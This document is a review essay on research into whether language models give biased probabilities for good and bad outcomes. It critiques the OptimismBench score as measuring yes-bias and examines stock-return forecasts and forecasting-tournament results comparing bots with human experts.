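Anxiety and joy survived the retelling about equally well, so negative emotions had no advantage. They also became milder, with angry posts moving from 1.3 to 2.2 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), while joyful posts stayed close to 7. Rewriting for a human had a much larger effect, and 55% of the anxious posts became hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model learned in training to treat positive messages as helpful.

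The drift was not always positive. In a related experiment, a post that mixed excitement with terror about a new job went from clearly positive to slightly negative. One person's worries about a new job also differ from a safety warning, and a model might make the worries sound more positive but keep the warning accurate.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains about whether a university should host a controversial speaker offer a closer comparison for threats. The original text contained four arguments, including a warning about violence, a warning about the university's reputation and an appeal to free speech. After 100 steps, 29% of the key ideas in the violence warning survived, compared with 27% for the free speech argument and 15% for the reputation warning. The researchers conclude that persuasive arguments survive better, whichever side they support. They did not set out to test threat bias,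 but a strong general preference for threats should have produced a wider gap between the violence warning and the free speech argument.

### When a model must choose between positive and negative

Ghafouri and Ferrara relied on a language model to judge tone, and such judgments could lean negative. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) found that whether they do depends on the answer format. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to judge 213 news headlines while playing various survey respondents. When rating the headlines from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive), the models showed no clear common bias compared with human ratings.

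How positively the models rated the same headlines depended on the question format. On the scale, about 40% of the ratings were positive. When the models had to choose between the arbitrary letters K and L, one for positive and one for negative, the positive share fell to about 25%. The models also favoured the word "no". When asked whether a headline was negative, so that "no" meant positive, they classified 59% of the headlines as positive.

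Lu and colleagues found a similar shift when they asked models about 210 value statements, such as whether abortion should be legal. About 75% of the answers expressed support on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 61% did when the models had to say yes or no. Opposing a statement is not pessimism, so this result points to a general effect of the answer format.

The question format could affect judgments of risk. A model that favours "no" would sound reassuring if asked whether a mushroom is dangerous and alarming if asked whether it is safe. Neither answer would indicate the probability of poisoning. A numerical forecast is closer to the scale format, in which Lu and colleagues found no clear negative bias, but they asked about the tone of headlines, not future events.

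### From keeping a threat to overestimating it

Like Blaine and Boyer's participants, a model could favour warnings without overestimating the danger.

Some evidence suggests that negative retelling changes how people judge risk. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) set up 14 chains of eight positions each and gave the first person in each chain articles about either nuclear energy or food additives, with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Messages about nuclear energy became more negative along the chain, while those about food additives showed no significant trend. Participants rated the risk before and after taking part, and their ratings rose by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was larger among people who had received more negative messages. Knowing more about the subject beforehand reduced this effect.

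Jagiello and Hills showed the balanced articles to some of the people in sixth position, but these people still wrote more negative messages about nuclear energy than the people who had started the chains. Risk ratings reflect dread as well as perceived probability, so even this experiment did not measure whether people overestimated probabilities.

A language model could overestimate a risk when it forecasts from news summaries that it or another model wrote. Suppose an article reports tremors under a volcano and says that geologists put the chance of an eruption this year at 5%. If the summary keeps the tremors but drops the 5%, the forecasting model gets only the alarming part.

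Retelling can remove this kind of information quickly. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara had a news article about a plan to renovate libraries retold 100 times in sequence. Half of the cautious wording was gone after one retelling and half of the percentages within three, but the name of the city remained throughout. The lost wording included a warning that the budget was "likely to increase". Retelling can also make claims less confident. In a test with ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, all ten moved toward the same moderate level of confidence.

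Summaries would make forecasts more pessimistic only if they dropped reassuring details more often than doubts about good news. If they dropped both equally often, a forecaster would overestimate the chances of both the eruption and a peace deal, which is yes-bias. The alarming browser summaries fit the pessimistic pattern, but the life stories and the posts rewritten for human readers changed in the opposite direction. A forecaster with information about how rarely volcanoes erupt might also be unaffected by a summary's tone.

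Acerbi and Stubbersfield, Perez and colleagues, and Ghafouri and Ferrara measured the retold texts but did not ask a model to forecast from them, so their experiments don't test whether retelling biases forecasts. To test this directly, researchers could ask one model for the probabilities of matched good and bad events twice, once with the full articles and once with summaries.

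## Probabilities for good and bad outcomes of the same case

A more direct test of pessimism is to ask a model how likely a good outcome is and, separately, how likely the matching bad outcome is. Cho and Koshiyama did this in OptimismBench, the test of 16 models mentioned earlier. In one of its 60 main scenarios, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but finds some topics less familiar than others. The model estimates, from 0 to 100, the probability that the student passes and, in a separate query, the probability that the student does not pass.

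There are ten scenarios on each of six topics: studying, work projects, business, public policy, health habits and everyday tasks such as selling furniture. Cho and Koshiyama gave no base rates and chose cases where a reasonable estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. They usually asked each question 5 to 10 times and averaged the answers. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model's repeated estimates vary most near the middle of the scale, so repetition helps with such uncertain cases. Cho and Koshiyama left out answers of exactly 50, which they treated as refusals to judge, but keeping them would have changed no score by more than 1.3 points.

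The score for each pair of answers is

score = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

Suppose a model gives the student a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing. The second answer implies a 50% chance of passing, 10 points lower than the first, so the score is +10. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative score pessimistic.

By this standard, fourteen models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). The two pessimistic models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). Every model scored zero on the questions that stated the base rate. Taken at face value, these results would mean that most models tend to be optimistic.

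### What the score measures

Removing the brackets turns the formula into

score = P(good) + P(bad) − 100

Swapping the good and bad answers therefore doesn't change the score. The score shows whether the two answers add up to more or less than 100, but not whether the model is optimistic or pessimistic.

| Hypothetical model | P(good) | P(bad) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects success | 70 | 15 | −15 |
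| Expects failure | 15 | 70 | −15 |
| Almost certain of success | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Almost certain of failure | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Gives 60 to whatever the question names | 60 | 60 | +20 |

The top row uses Cho and Koshiyama's illustration of a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. These answers make success more than four times as likely as failure, yet their negative score counts as pessimism. Among real answers, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, which Cho and Koshiyama also label pessimistic.

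The score measures yes-bias, the average of the signed errors on the good and bad outcomes. The true probabilities of passing and not passing always add up to 100, so this average is exactly half the score, whatever the individual probabilities are. GLM-4.7-flash therefore overestimated the probabilities of these outcomes by 8.3 points on average, while Sonnet underestimated them by almost 4. These are real errors, and the method detects them without anyone knowing how the cases turned out. Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise the problem, since they attribute GPT-5.4-mini's high score to inflation of both answers, but they still count the model among the fourteen optimistic ones.

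Several of their other results need the same correction. Adding one sentence of good or bad news to a scenario moved the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet by 7 to 15 points but did not change the sign of either model's score. Cho and Koshiyama take this to mean that the bias is stable. But good news should raise the chance of success and lower the chance of failure by similar amounts, so the total of the two would hardly change even if the model had become much more hopeful.

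They also tested 17 models in six languages and found that scores varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages. From this they conclude that models do not inherit the differences in positivity that other researchers have found between human languages. However, a model could be more hopeful in one language than in another and still have the same total in both.

In the scenarios about health habits, GPT-5.4-mini scored +19.9 and Sonnet −10.2. Each score is based on the total of two answers, so the 30-point gap means the models' single answers differ by about 15 percentage points on average. Cho and Koshiyama write that the models' answers about whether someone will keep exercising differ by the full 30 points.

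In a smaller trial with seven models, they applied the formula to ratings of how significant the opportunities and risks in a scenario were. They conclude from scores of +16 to +42 that models find opportunities more significant than risks. But a model that rated both at 70 out of 100 would score +40 despite finding them equally significant, because the two ratings need not add up to 100. Their comparison of base models with post-trained versions uses the same score, so it also measures changes in yes-bias.

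### What the separate averages show

For six models, Cho and Koshiyama also published the average probabilities of the good and bad outcomes, which give some information about valence. To compare the models, we can remove yes-bias by subtracting half of any excess over 100 in the sum of the two averages from each, or adding half of any shortfall. GPT-5.4-mini's averages sum to 113.1, so subtracting 6.55 points from each leaves 50.8 for good outcomes and 49.2 for bad ones.

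| Model | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Published score | Good outcomes after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

(The scores for GPT-5.4, Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3.1 differ slightly from the main results because these averages come from a trial with five runs.)

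The adjustment shrinks the gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet from 20.8 points to 3.5. Sonnet is also no longer the most pessimistic of the six models, because Haiku and Gemini Pro, which both count as optimistic in the main results, gave good outcomes a slightly smaller share. Cho and Koshiyama give no margins of error for these averages, so the order of Sonnet, Haiku and Gemini Pro is uncertain. They also give two versions of GPT-5.4-mini's averages, and with the other version (56.7 and 56.4), the adjusted gap to Sonnet is 2.9 points.

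Even the adjusted figures don't show that any model is biased, because the scenarios are invented and nobody can find out how often the good outcomes would happen. For a complementary pair, pessimistic tilt equals the true chance of the good outcome minus the adjusted estimate. Sonnet is therefore 2.7 points too pessimistic if the good outcomes happen 50% of the time on average, but 2.3 points too optimistic if they happen 45% of the time.

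Cho and Koshiyama nevertheless conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities without overestimating risks. They describe its estimates for bad outcomes as nearly accurate because their average, 48.9, is close to 50. But 50 is only the middle of the scale. If 40% of such exams, product launches and exercise plans failed, Sonnet would overestimate failure by about 9 points.

Compression toward 50% can also look like pessimism or optimism here when the good and bad outcomes have different base rates. It makes a model seem too pessimistic when success is more likely and too optimistic when failure is more likely. The two answers still add up to 100, so the score doesn't reveal the compression.

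Another problem is that many of the bad outcomes are worded as negations of the good ones, such as "does not pass". A model may judge negated statements differently from plain ones, regardless of whether the outcome is bad. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested this with 160 labelling tasks that mostly had no good or bad outcome, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote out its probabilities, it overestimated them by an average of 4.6 points for negated statements and only 0.9 for plain ones.

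In OptimismBench, the same habit would lower the adjusted estimate for good outcomes by about 1.9 points, even in a model with no pessimism. That is more than half the gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet. A test of valence would also need questions that negate the bad outcome, such as whether the student will "not fail".

### Why the two answers do not add up

Psychologists have long studied how people's probabilities for related events fit together. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. They weigh the evidence, or support, for one description against the support for its alternative:

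P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If passing the exam has a support of 6 and failing has a support of 4, the answers are 60% and 40%. In this theory, the answers for two complementary outcomes always add up to 100%.

When a case has three or more possible outcomes, a question about one of them groups the others as "anything else". People judge a group of outcomes less likely when it is described as a whole than when its parts are listed, so their estimates for the separate outcomes add up to more than 100%. For the same reason, people should find it more likely that a project will "fail because of costs, delays or something else" than that it will "fail". A question that lists the ways something can go wrong could therefore lead someone with no bias toward bad outcomes to give an alarmingly high estimate.

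In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Fintan Costello and Paul Watts attribute these patterns to random memory errors. If people sometimes misremember whether an event occurred, their estimates move toward 50% on average. For two complementary events the shifts cancel out, but estimates for three equally likely outcomes might rise from 33.3% to 36.7% each and add up to 110%. Neither account of human judgment predicts that estimates for two complementary events will add up to 113% on average, as GPT-5.4-mini's did, or 92%, as Sonnet's did. A model that had copied either pattern from people would have scored close to zero on OptimismBench.

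Individual people are much less consistent than these averages suggest. Shortly before the 2020 American presidential election, researchers asked participants how likely Donald Trump was to win particular states, and how likely Joe Biden was to win them. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) analysed the answers of 553 participants. The two candidates' probabilities added up to totals that were, on average, 24.8 points above or below 100. This doesn't contradict support theory, because totals above and below 100 can cancel out when averaged across people.

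Imannezhad and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to answer the same questions as if it were each of those people. Its probabilities for the two candidates summed to within 0.01 percentage points of 100%. But GPT-5 could see its seven most recent questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so it could always see its answer about the other candidate. If it had given Trump 60%, it could subtract to get 40% for Biden. The models in OptimismBench could not see their answers about the opposite outcome.

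The method of obtaining the probability can matter more than the model. Li and colleagues found that when Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its probabilities, those for a statement and its negation added up to 105.4 on average. When they calculated the probabilities from the model's first token instead, the total was 73.6. In 196 of 480 pairs, these token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. By OptimismBench's standard, Qwen would count as mildly optimistic using the written probabilities and extremely pessimistic using the token probabilities, although few of the questions have a good or bad answer.

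Li and colleagues also looked for the human patterns that support theory predicts. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave three exhaustive labels a total of 114%, much as people would. Qwen's token probabilities for the three labels totalled 71%. Describing an outcome as a list ("either A or B") instead of as "not C" did not raise either model's estimates and, if anything, lowered them.

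Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistency by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a trader sells two tickets, using GPT-5.4-mini's average probabilities as prices. One sells for 57.3 cents and pays $1 if the good outcome happens. The other sells for 55.8 cents and pays $1 if the bad outcome happens. The trader collects $1.131 for the pair and pays out $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that makes money in every case is called a Dutch book.

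Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of various next-day stock returns, with each question in a separate session. They calculated the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of tickets traded, which ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more consistent probabilities also tended to have better Brier scores. So when a model's probabilities for the good and bad outcomes of a case add up to far more or less than 100%, its forecasts may be less accurate, whether they lean towards the good or the bad outcome.

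Both tests included GPT-OSS-120B. Its probabilities for complementary stock outcomes must have summed to within 0.4 points of 100 on average, because larger gaps would have allowed a larger profit. In OptimismBench, its pairs exceeded 100 by 6.3 points on average. The stock questions included 60 days of past returns, from which a model can count how often each result occurred, while the exam scenario includes no such data. Together with the zero scores on questions that stated a base rate, this suggests that yes-bias appears mainly when a model has no numbers to rely on.

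### Rosier forecasts for people

Comparing forecasts for people with forecasts for other things is a better way to isolate a preference for good outcomes. Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, asked GPT-4 to predict how things would turn out for individual people and found its forecasts much too positive. When they gave it the same data under the same conditions but framed the task as not being about people, the optimism diminished.

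This comparison rules out explanations that OptimismBench leaves open. A general bias toward answering yes, or a base rate misjudged only because of the numbers, should affect both versions of a task equally. Something about forecasting a person's future made GPT-4's answers more optimistic. Liu and Kirshner attribute part of the effect to descriptive information, which GPT-4 could use to build a positive story about the person.

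The result resembles human optimism bias, but people are mainly optimistic about their own lives, whereas GPT-4 was forecasting for others. GPT-4 may have learned this optimism from text in which people write hopefully about themselves or encourage someone else. Post-training that rewards kind answers could also produce it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the result is evidence against a general pessimistic bias in GPT-4.

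### Stock returns: high averages and missing gains

Forecasts of stock returns can be compared with actual returns. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for randomly chosen stocks and asked what return to expect the next month. They left out the companies' names to keep the model from recalling the actual returns.

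The 485 usable forecasts averaged 2.0% a month. The returns that GPT-4o had seen averaged 1.38%, and the actual returns in the following month averaged 1.12%. Monthly returns vary so much that the gap between forecasts and actual returns could be due to chance (p = 0.11). But an earlier draft by Chen and colleagues used almost 10,000 forecasts and found a clearly significant gap, with an average forecast of 2.2% and an average actual return of 1.1%.

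Yes-bias can't explain this optimism, because the question asks for a number and names no event. Part of the explanation is that only 0.6% of GPT-4o's forecasts were below zero, although stocks lose money in many months. Its typical and high forecasts were also above the corresponding historical averages. When Chen and colleagues asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the answers averaged 4.11%, which would compound to about 62% a year.

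GPT-4o's forecasts were less optimistic about very large gains. For each stock, it also gave a high figure and a low figure, with a 10% chance that the return would be above the high one and a 10% chance that it would be below the low one. Actual returns were above the high figure 19.3% of the time and below the low figure 11.4% of the time, so GPT-4o underestimated the chance of a very good month by 9.3 percentage points and the chance of a very bad one by only 1.4. Taken alone, this would look like pessimism. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of Clifton Green's January 2026 talk about this work, likewise describes the low figures as reasonable and the high ones as too low.

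The skew in stock returns is a simpler explanation for the missing gains than pessimism. A stock can lose at most 100% of its value but can gain far more, so the distribution of returns has a long upper tail. The earlier draft found signs that GPT-4o assumed a more symmetrical distribution, which would make its high figure too low. The difference was also much smaller in that draft's larger sample, where 12.6% of returns exceeded the high figure and 10.3% fell below the low one.

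Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to divide its probability among ranges of returns from −30% to +30%. This format is a good test of optimism or pessimism because the total is fixed, so the model can't inflate the probabilities of both gains and losses. GPT-4o gave positive returns more probability than they had in the historical data. This format makes people less optimistic, but it didn't have that effect on GPT-4o.

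In another experiment, Chen and colleagues compared how GPT-4o and participants in 1,283 online contests ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. Both predicted that recent trends would continue, although the stocks in these contests tended to reverse direction. People gave more weight to past losses than to past gains, as negativity bias would suggest, while GPT-4o gave more weight to recent gains.

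GPT-4o's optimism also depended on how Chen and colleagues presented the data. Its forecasts were above the historical average when they showed it a bar chart of a stock's monthly returns, but below average when they showed it a line chart of the same stock's price. The difference was 1.76 percentage points a month, almost as large as the 2.0% that GPT-4o forecast from the numbers alone. People in an earlier study had reacted in the opposite way, with higher expectations after seeing price charts.

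## Forecasting tournaments: overestimating the event that the question names

Forecasting tournaments ask about real events, so researchers can check the forecasts, which they can't do for the invented exams and start-ups that Cho and Koshiyama used. The organisers publish questions, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June, then collect probabilities and score them after the deadline. A question "resolves yes" if the event happens and "resolves no" if it doesn't. Researchers can then calculate the signed error of any person or model that took part.

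Many of these questions are about whether something disruptive will happen, such as a government falling or a company going bankrupt, so a bias toward answering yes can look like alarmism.

A model's signed error also depends on where the questions come from. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses two sets of questions about events after 1 March 2026. The 300 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, resolved yes 22% of the time, and the 232 written by AI agents resolved yes 63% of the time. A model that answered 45% to every question would, on average, overestimate by 23 points on the Polymarket set and underestimate by 18 points on the other, even though it had no preference for yes or no.

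### Early models leaned both ways

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite et al., 2024) reported an early sign of yes-bias. Twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, forecast 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The questions covered subjects such as conflict in the Middle East, interest rates, literary prizes and air quality in India. The models' 1,007 forecasts gave an average probability of 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. The paper compares this with acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of content.

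The 12-point gap is based on only 31 outcomes. Even if every event had a 57% probability, 14 or fewer would happen about one time in eight, so chance could explain the gap. The study's significance test doesn't settle this because it compared the forecasts with 50%, not with the outcomes. No one sorted the events into good and bad ones, either.

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite bias in PaLM 2, a Google model. The questions came from a prediction market inside Google, where employees trade a virtual currency. They covered 78 events that were still undecided on 1 August 2022, just after the model's training data ended. PaLM 2's average forecast was 25%. When each question was reversed, so that "Candidate A becomes president" turned into "Candidate A does not become president", the average was 60%. The two averages should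 add up to 100% but came to about 86%. This is a yes-bias of −7 points, which means a bias toward "no".

Reversing the questions gives better evidence than an average forecast, because the result doesn't depend on how many of the events happened. But the bias didn't make PaLM 2's forecasts for the original questions too low. Pratt and colleagues published separate Brier scores for events that happened and events that did not, and these imply that about 26% of the events happened, almost exactly the model's average forecast. The employees' market averaged 33%, so the employees overestimated how likely these events were.

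PaLM 2 also had a slightly better Brier score than the market (0.122 against 0.133). Pratt and colleagues attribute this to its low forecasts, which scored well because most of the events never happened. To correct for this, they gave equal total weight to the events that happened and those that did not, and people then scored better than PaLM 2. However, the weighted score rewards overestimation, because a forecaster who knows only that 26% of the events will happen gets the best weighted score by answering 50%.

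PaLM 2 gave higher probabilities when it had to write out its reasons first. Schoenegger and colleagues asked their models to give reasons before a probability, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

Models can also lean toward "no" when they answer in words. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models survey-style questions about legal texts. In one version, the models chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", and in another they answered a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this clause valid?" In English, all five models rejected the statement more often in the yes-or-no version. GPT-4o did so 63% of the time, compared with 37% when it chose between labels. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

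The counts don't support Braun's conclusion that the models prefer the word "no" whatever it means. When the question was whether the model disagreed with a statement, "no" meant that the statement was right. GPT-4o's choices between labels imply 2,129 "no" answers to that question, but it gave only 1,476. Under both wordings, all five models rejected the statement more often than their label choices imply, so they seem to have resisted the claim in the question, which is the reverse of acquiescence. Braun always put the same label first, so the models may instead have favoured the first label on the list.

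*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others strongly favoured "no". A model's answers in words are also a poor guide to its numerical forecasts. For example, GPT-4o was too reluctant to agree with statements about legal texts, but it overestimated the probability of events when forecasting Metaculus questions.

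### Overestimates on 568 questions

Spiro calculated the signed errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on those questions. The 568 questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, and at least 20 people had forecast each one. On average, GPT-4o overestimated by 11.8 percentage points, Claude by 7.1 and Gemini by 14.0. The standard error of each average is just under 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the overestimates.

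Nearly all of the calibration error was in this direction, since each model's expected calibration error was about as large as its signed error (11.5, 7.9 and 14.9 points).

When the models said about 50%, the events typically happened less than half the time. Compression toward 50% can't explain this by itself, because it doesn't change a forecast of 50%. Either yes-bias or ignorance can explain it. If a model says 50% whenever it has no idea, and most of the events never happen, its 50% forecasts will be too high. Reversed questions like those of Pratt and colleagues would distinguish the two explanations, but Spiro did not ask any.

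The models may have known some of the answers, because Spiro ran them in 2025 and their training data could have included reports of events from earlier years. Spiro flagged 154 of the questions (27%) as likely leaks because all three models answered them correctly and with near certainty. Knowing the answer moves an error toward zero. If the errors on the flagged questions were close to zero, GPT-4o overestimated by about 16 points on the rest. But the flagged questions also include easy ones, such as whether a very unlikely disaster would happen within a month, and leaving those out makes a model look worse than it is.

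The study also includes only questions that had resolved by the end of 2025, so it may contain too many events that happened early. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* describes this problem. An excess of early events would make the models' overestimation look smaller, so it can't be the cause.

The errors varied widely by subject. The figures below are average signed errors in percentage points. The human figures come from Metaculus's combined community forecast.

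| Subject | Questions resolved before / after ChatGPT's launch | Models | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |

The models overestimated the probability of the named event by far the most on technology questions and the least on geopolitics questions. Technology questions often ask whether a company or laboratory will reach some milestone, which is seldom a threat. If the models exaggerated threats, their largest errors should be in geopolitics and health, which include wars and epidemics.

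This is only a rough test, because each subject includes both good and bad events, such as new vaccines and epidemics in health. Events may also be rarer in some subjects than in others, and compression toward 50% inflates the error where events are rare. Chance also affects the averages, because the models' errors were large enough that an average over 16 questions has a standard error of about 10 points.

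### Did the models learn this from people?

Spiro's argument that the models inherited their errors from people rests on the correlation of 0.87 across these five subjects before ChatGPT's launch. Without technology, the correlation falls to 0.55, and four pairs of random numbers would show one at least that strong, positive or negative, almost half the time. In health, people were nearly right on average while the models overestimated by 12 points, so the models can't have copied that error from these forecasters. The correlation of −0.28 for later questions is also weak evidence against inheritance, since Spiro found that a change this large between the two periods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92).

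The shared outcomes are a problem for any correlation between signed errors, because they can make the errors correlate even when the forecasts are far apart. Suppose two forecasters answer 50% to every question. Both have an error of −0.5 when an event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated. The correlation would still be perfect if one always said 10% and the other always said 90%.

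Forecasts that vary at random don't remove the problem. If two people pick their numbers at random, with no connection to each other or to the events, the expected correlation between their errors is

variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)

where variance measures how widely the values are spread. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If each person's forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their variance is 0.0625. The correlation is then 0.25 / 0.3125, or 0.80.

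Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors and concluded that the models work almost like a single forecaster. The random guessers' errors would be even more strongly correlated, although the guessers share no beliefs. The models' forecasts were not random, so they may well share beliefs, but this correlation doesn't show that they do. It would be better to correlate their forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not, so that differences in outcome can't affect the correlation.

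In the comparison between subjects, if one fewer of the events in the 16 technology questions had happened, the average error would have been 6 points higher for both models and people.

People tend to overestimate the chance of the event that a question names, and models could have learned this bias from them. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) studied online prediction markets, some of which were about whether the market's creator would achieve a personal goal. In the first week of the other markets, events priced at 50% happened only 41% to 43% of the time, but this bias had disappeared by the day before the markets closed. Personal goals with an opening price of 50% were achieved 45% of the time, while those priced at 50% a week later were achieved only 38% of the time, so by then people overestimated personal goals more than other events.

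Still, models could have a yes-bias without copying it from anyone. People tend to write a forecasting question when an event has started to look possible, and the background they supply often explains why the event might happen. A forecaster who relies on that background will see more reasons for yes than for no.

### Tournament results for newer systems

The models in these studies are now old, and the best forecasting systems have become much more accurate. Since 2024, Metaculus has compared the combined forecasts of the best bots, which are automated forecasters built on language models, with the combined forecasts of professionals it chose for their strong records. A negative score means the bots did worse. The 2024 and 2025 results come from a Metaculus review of its own research, and the latest from its analysis of its spring 2026 tournament.

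| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but when the bots did better, their margin was often larger. On yes-or-no questions, where a bias toward yes would hurt their forecasts, the bots scored −2.51, up from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

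A score near zero doesn't rule out a yes-bias, since the bots and the professionals could both have one. The score also reflects whole systems, not just the models. For example, Metaculus's instructions for its own bots include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, shows similar progress. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the best model's Brier score in October 2025 as 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms.

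Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the comparison because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the different dates becomes less reliable over time.

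*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different objection, that any yes-bias in a system's forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions might come from the market. Forecasters receive the current market price for these questions. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than that price and none clearly beat it, so a system could do well by staying close to it.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judges the best bots and the best people too close to tell apart. People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which was open to both, and a bot came third. In another example from the article, two commercial systems were asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster answered 5% to 10%. The outcome won't be known for years, but naming a welcome event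 in the question was not enough to make either system give it a high probability.

### Which way newer models err

Unlike tournament scores, calibration curves show the direction of a model's errors. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on 464 Metaculus questions. When the models gave an event less than a 10% chance, they were about right. Their overestimates were mostly for events they considered likely. GPT-4.1 was well calibrated up to about 70%, but events to which it gave a higher chance happened much less often than it predicted. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was nearly certain of some events, only half of which happened.

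Yes-bias fits the overestimates among high forecasts, although a general yes-bias should raise low forecasts too. The pattern doesn't look like alarm about rare dangers, which should make low forecasts too high, or like compression toward 50%, which would make high forecasts too low.

The direction of the error also depended on the prompt. Lu had the models write a scene, set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous forecasters discuss the question. With this prompt, both Claude Sonnet models gave about a 50% chance to events that happened 80% of the time.

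Lu's comparison of experts with o3, the best model, needs correcting because it appears to set a median against an average. The study reports that experts were far more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against o3's 0.1352. But 0.0225 is the median of the experts' scores on individual questions. Their average was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's score, though they answered only some of the questions.

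The best evidence on more recent models comes from a later set of 287 questions by Wang and colleagues. They asked each model to forecast as if the date were 1 July 2026 and let it search only material published before then. On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, six of the eight models did about as well as the market price. Over all 287 questions, the expected calibration error was 5.8 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11.0 for Claude Opus 5.5.

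Wang and colleagues did not publish signed errors, but these figures limit how large they can be. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the signed error, so it can't be larger than the expected calibration error. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were therefore at most 5.8 points too high or too low on average, about half of GPT-4o's overestimate in Spiro's study. The limit for Claude Opus 5.5 is 11 points, so its forecasts could still be considerably biased.

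The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions. In the set of 287, 62% resolved yes, so pulling forecasts toward 50% would make them too low on average, which could cancel out a yes-bias. That rate may be high partly because the set includes only questions that had resolved by mid-September. Some questions had deadlines as late as December, so this cutoff favours events that happened early.

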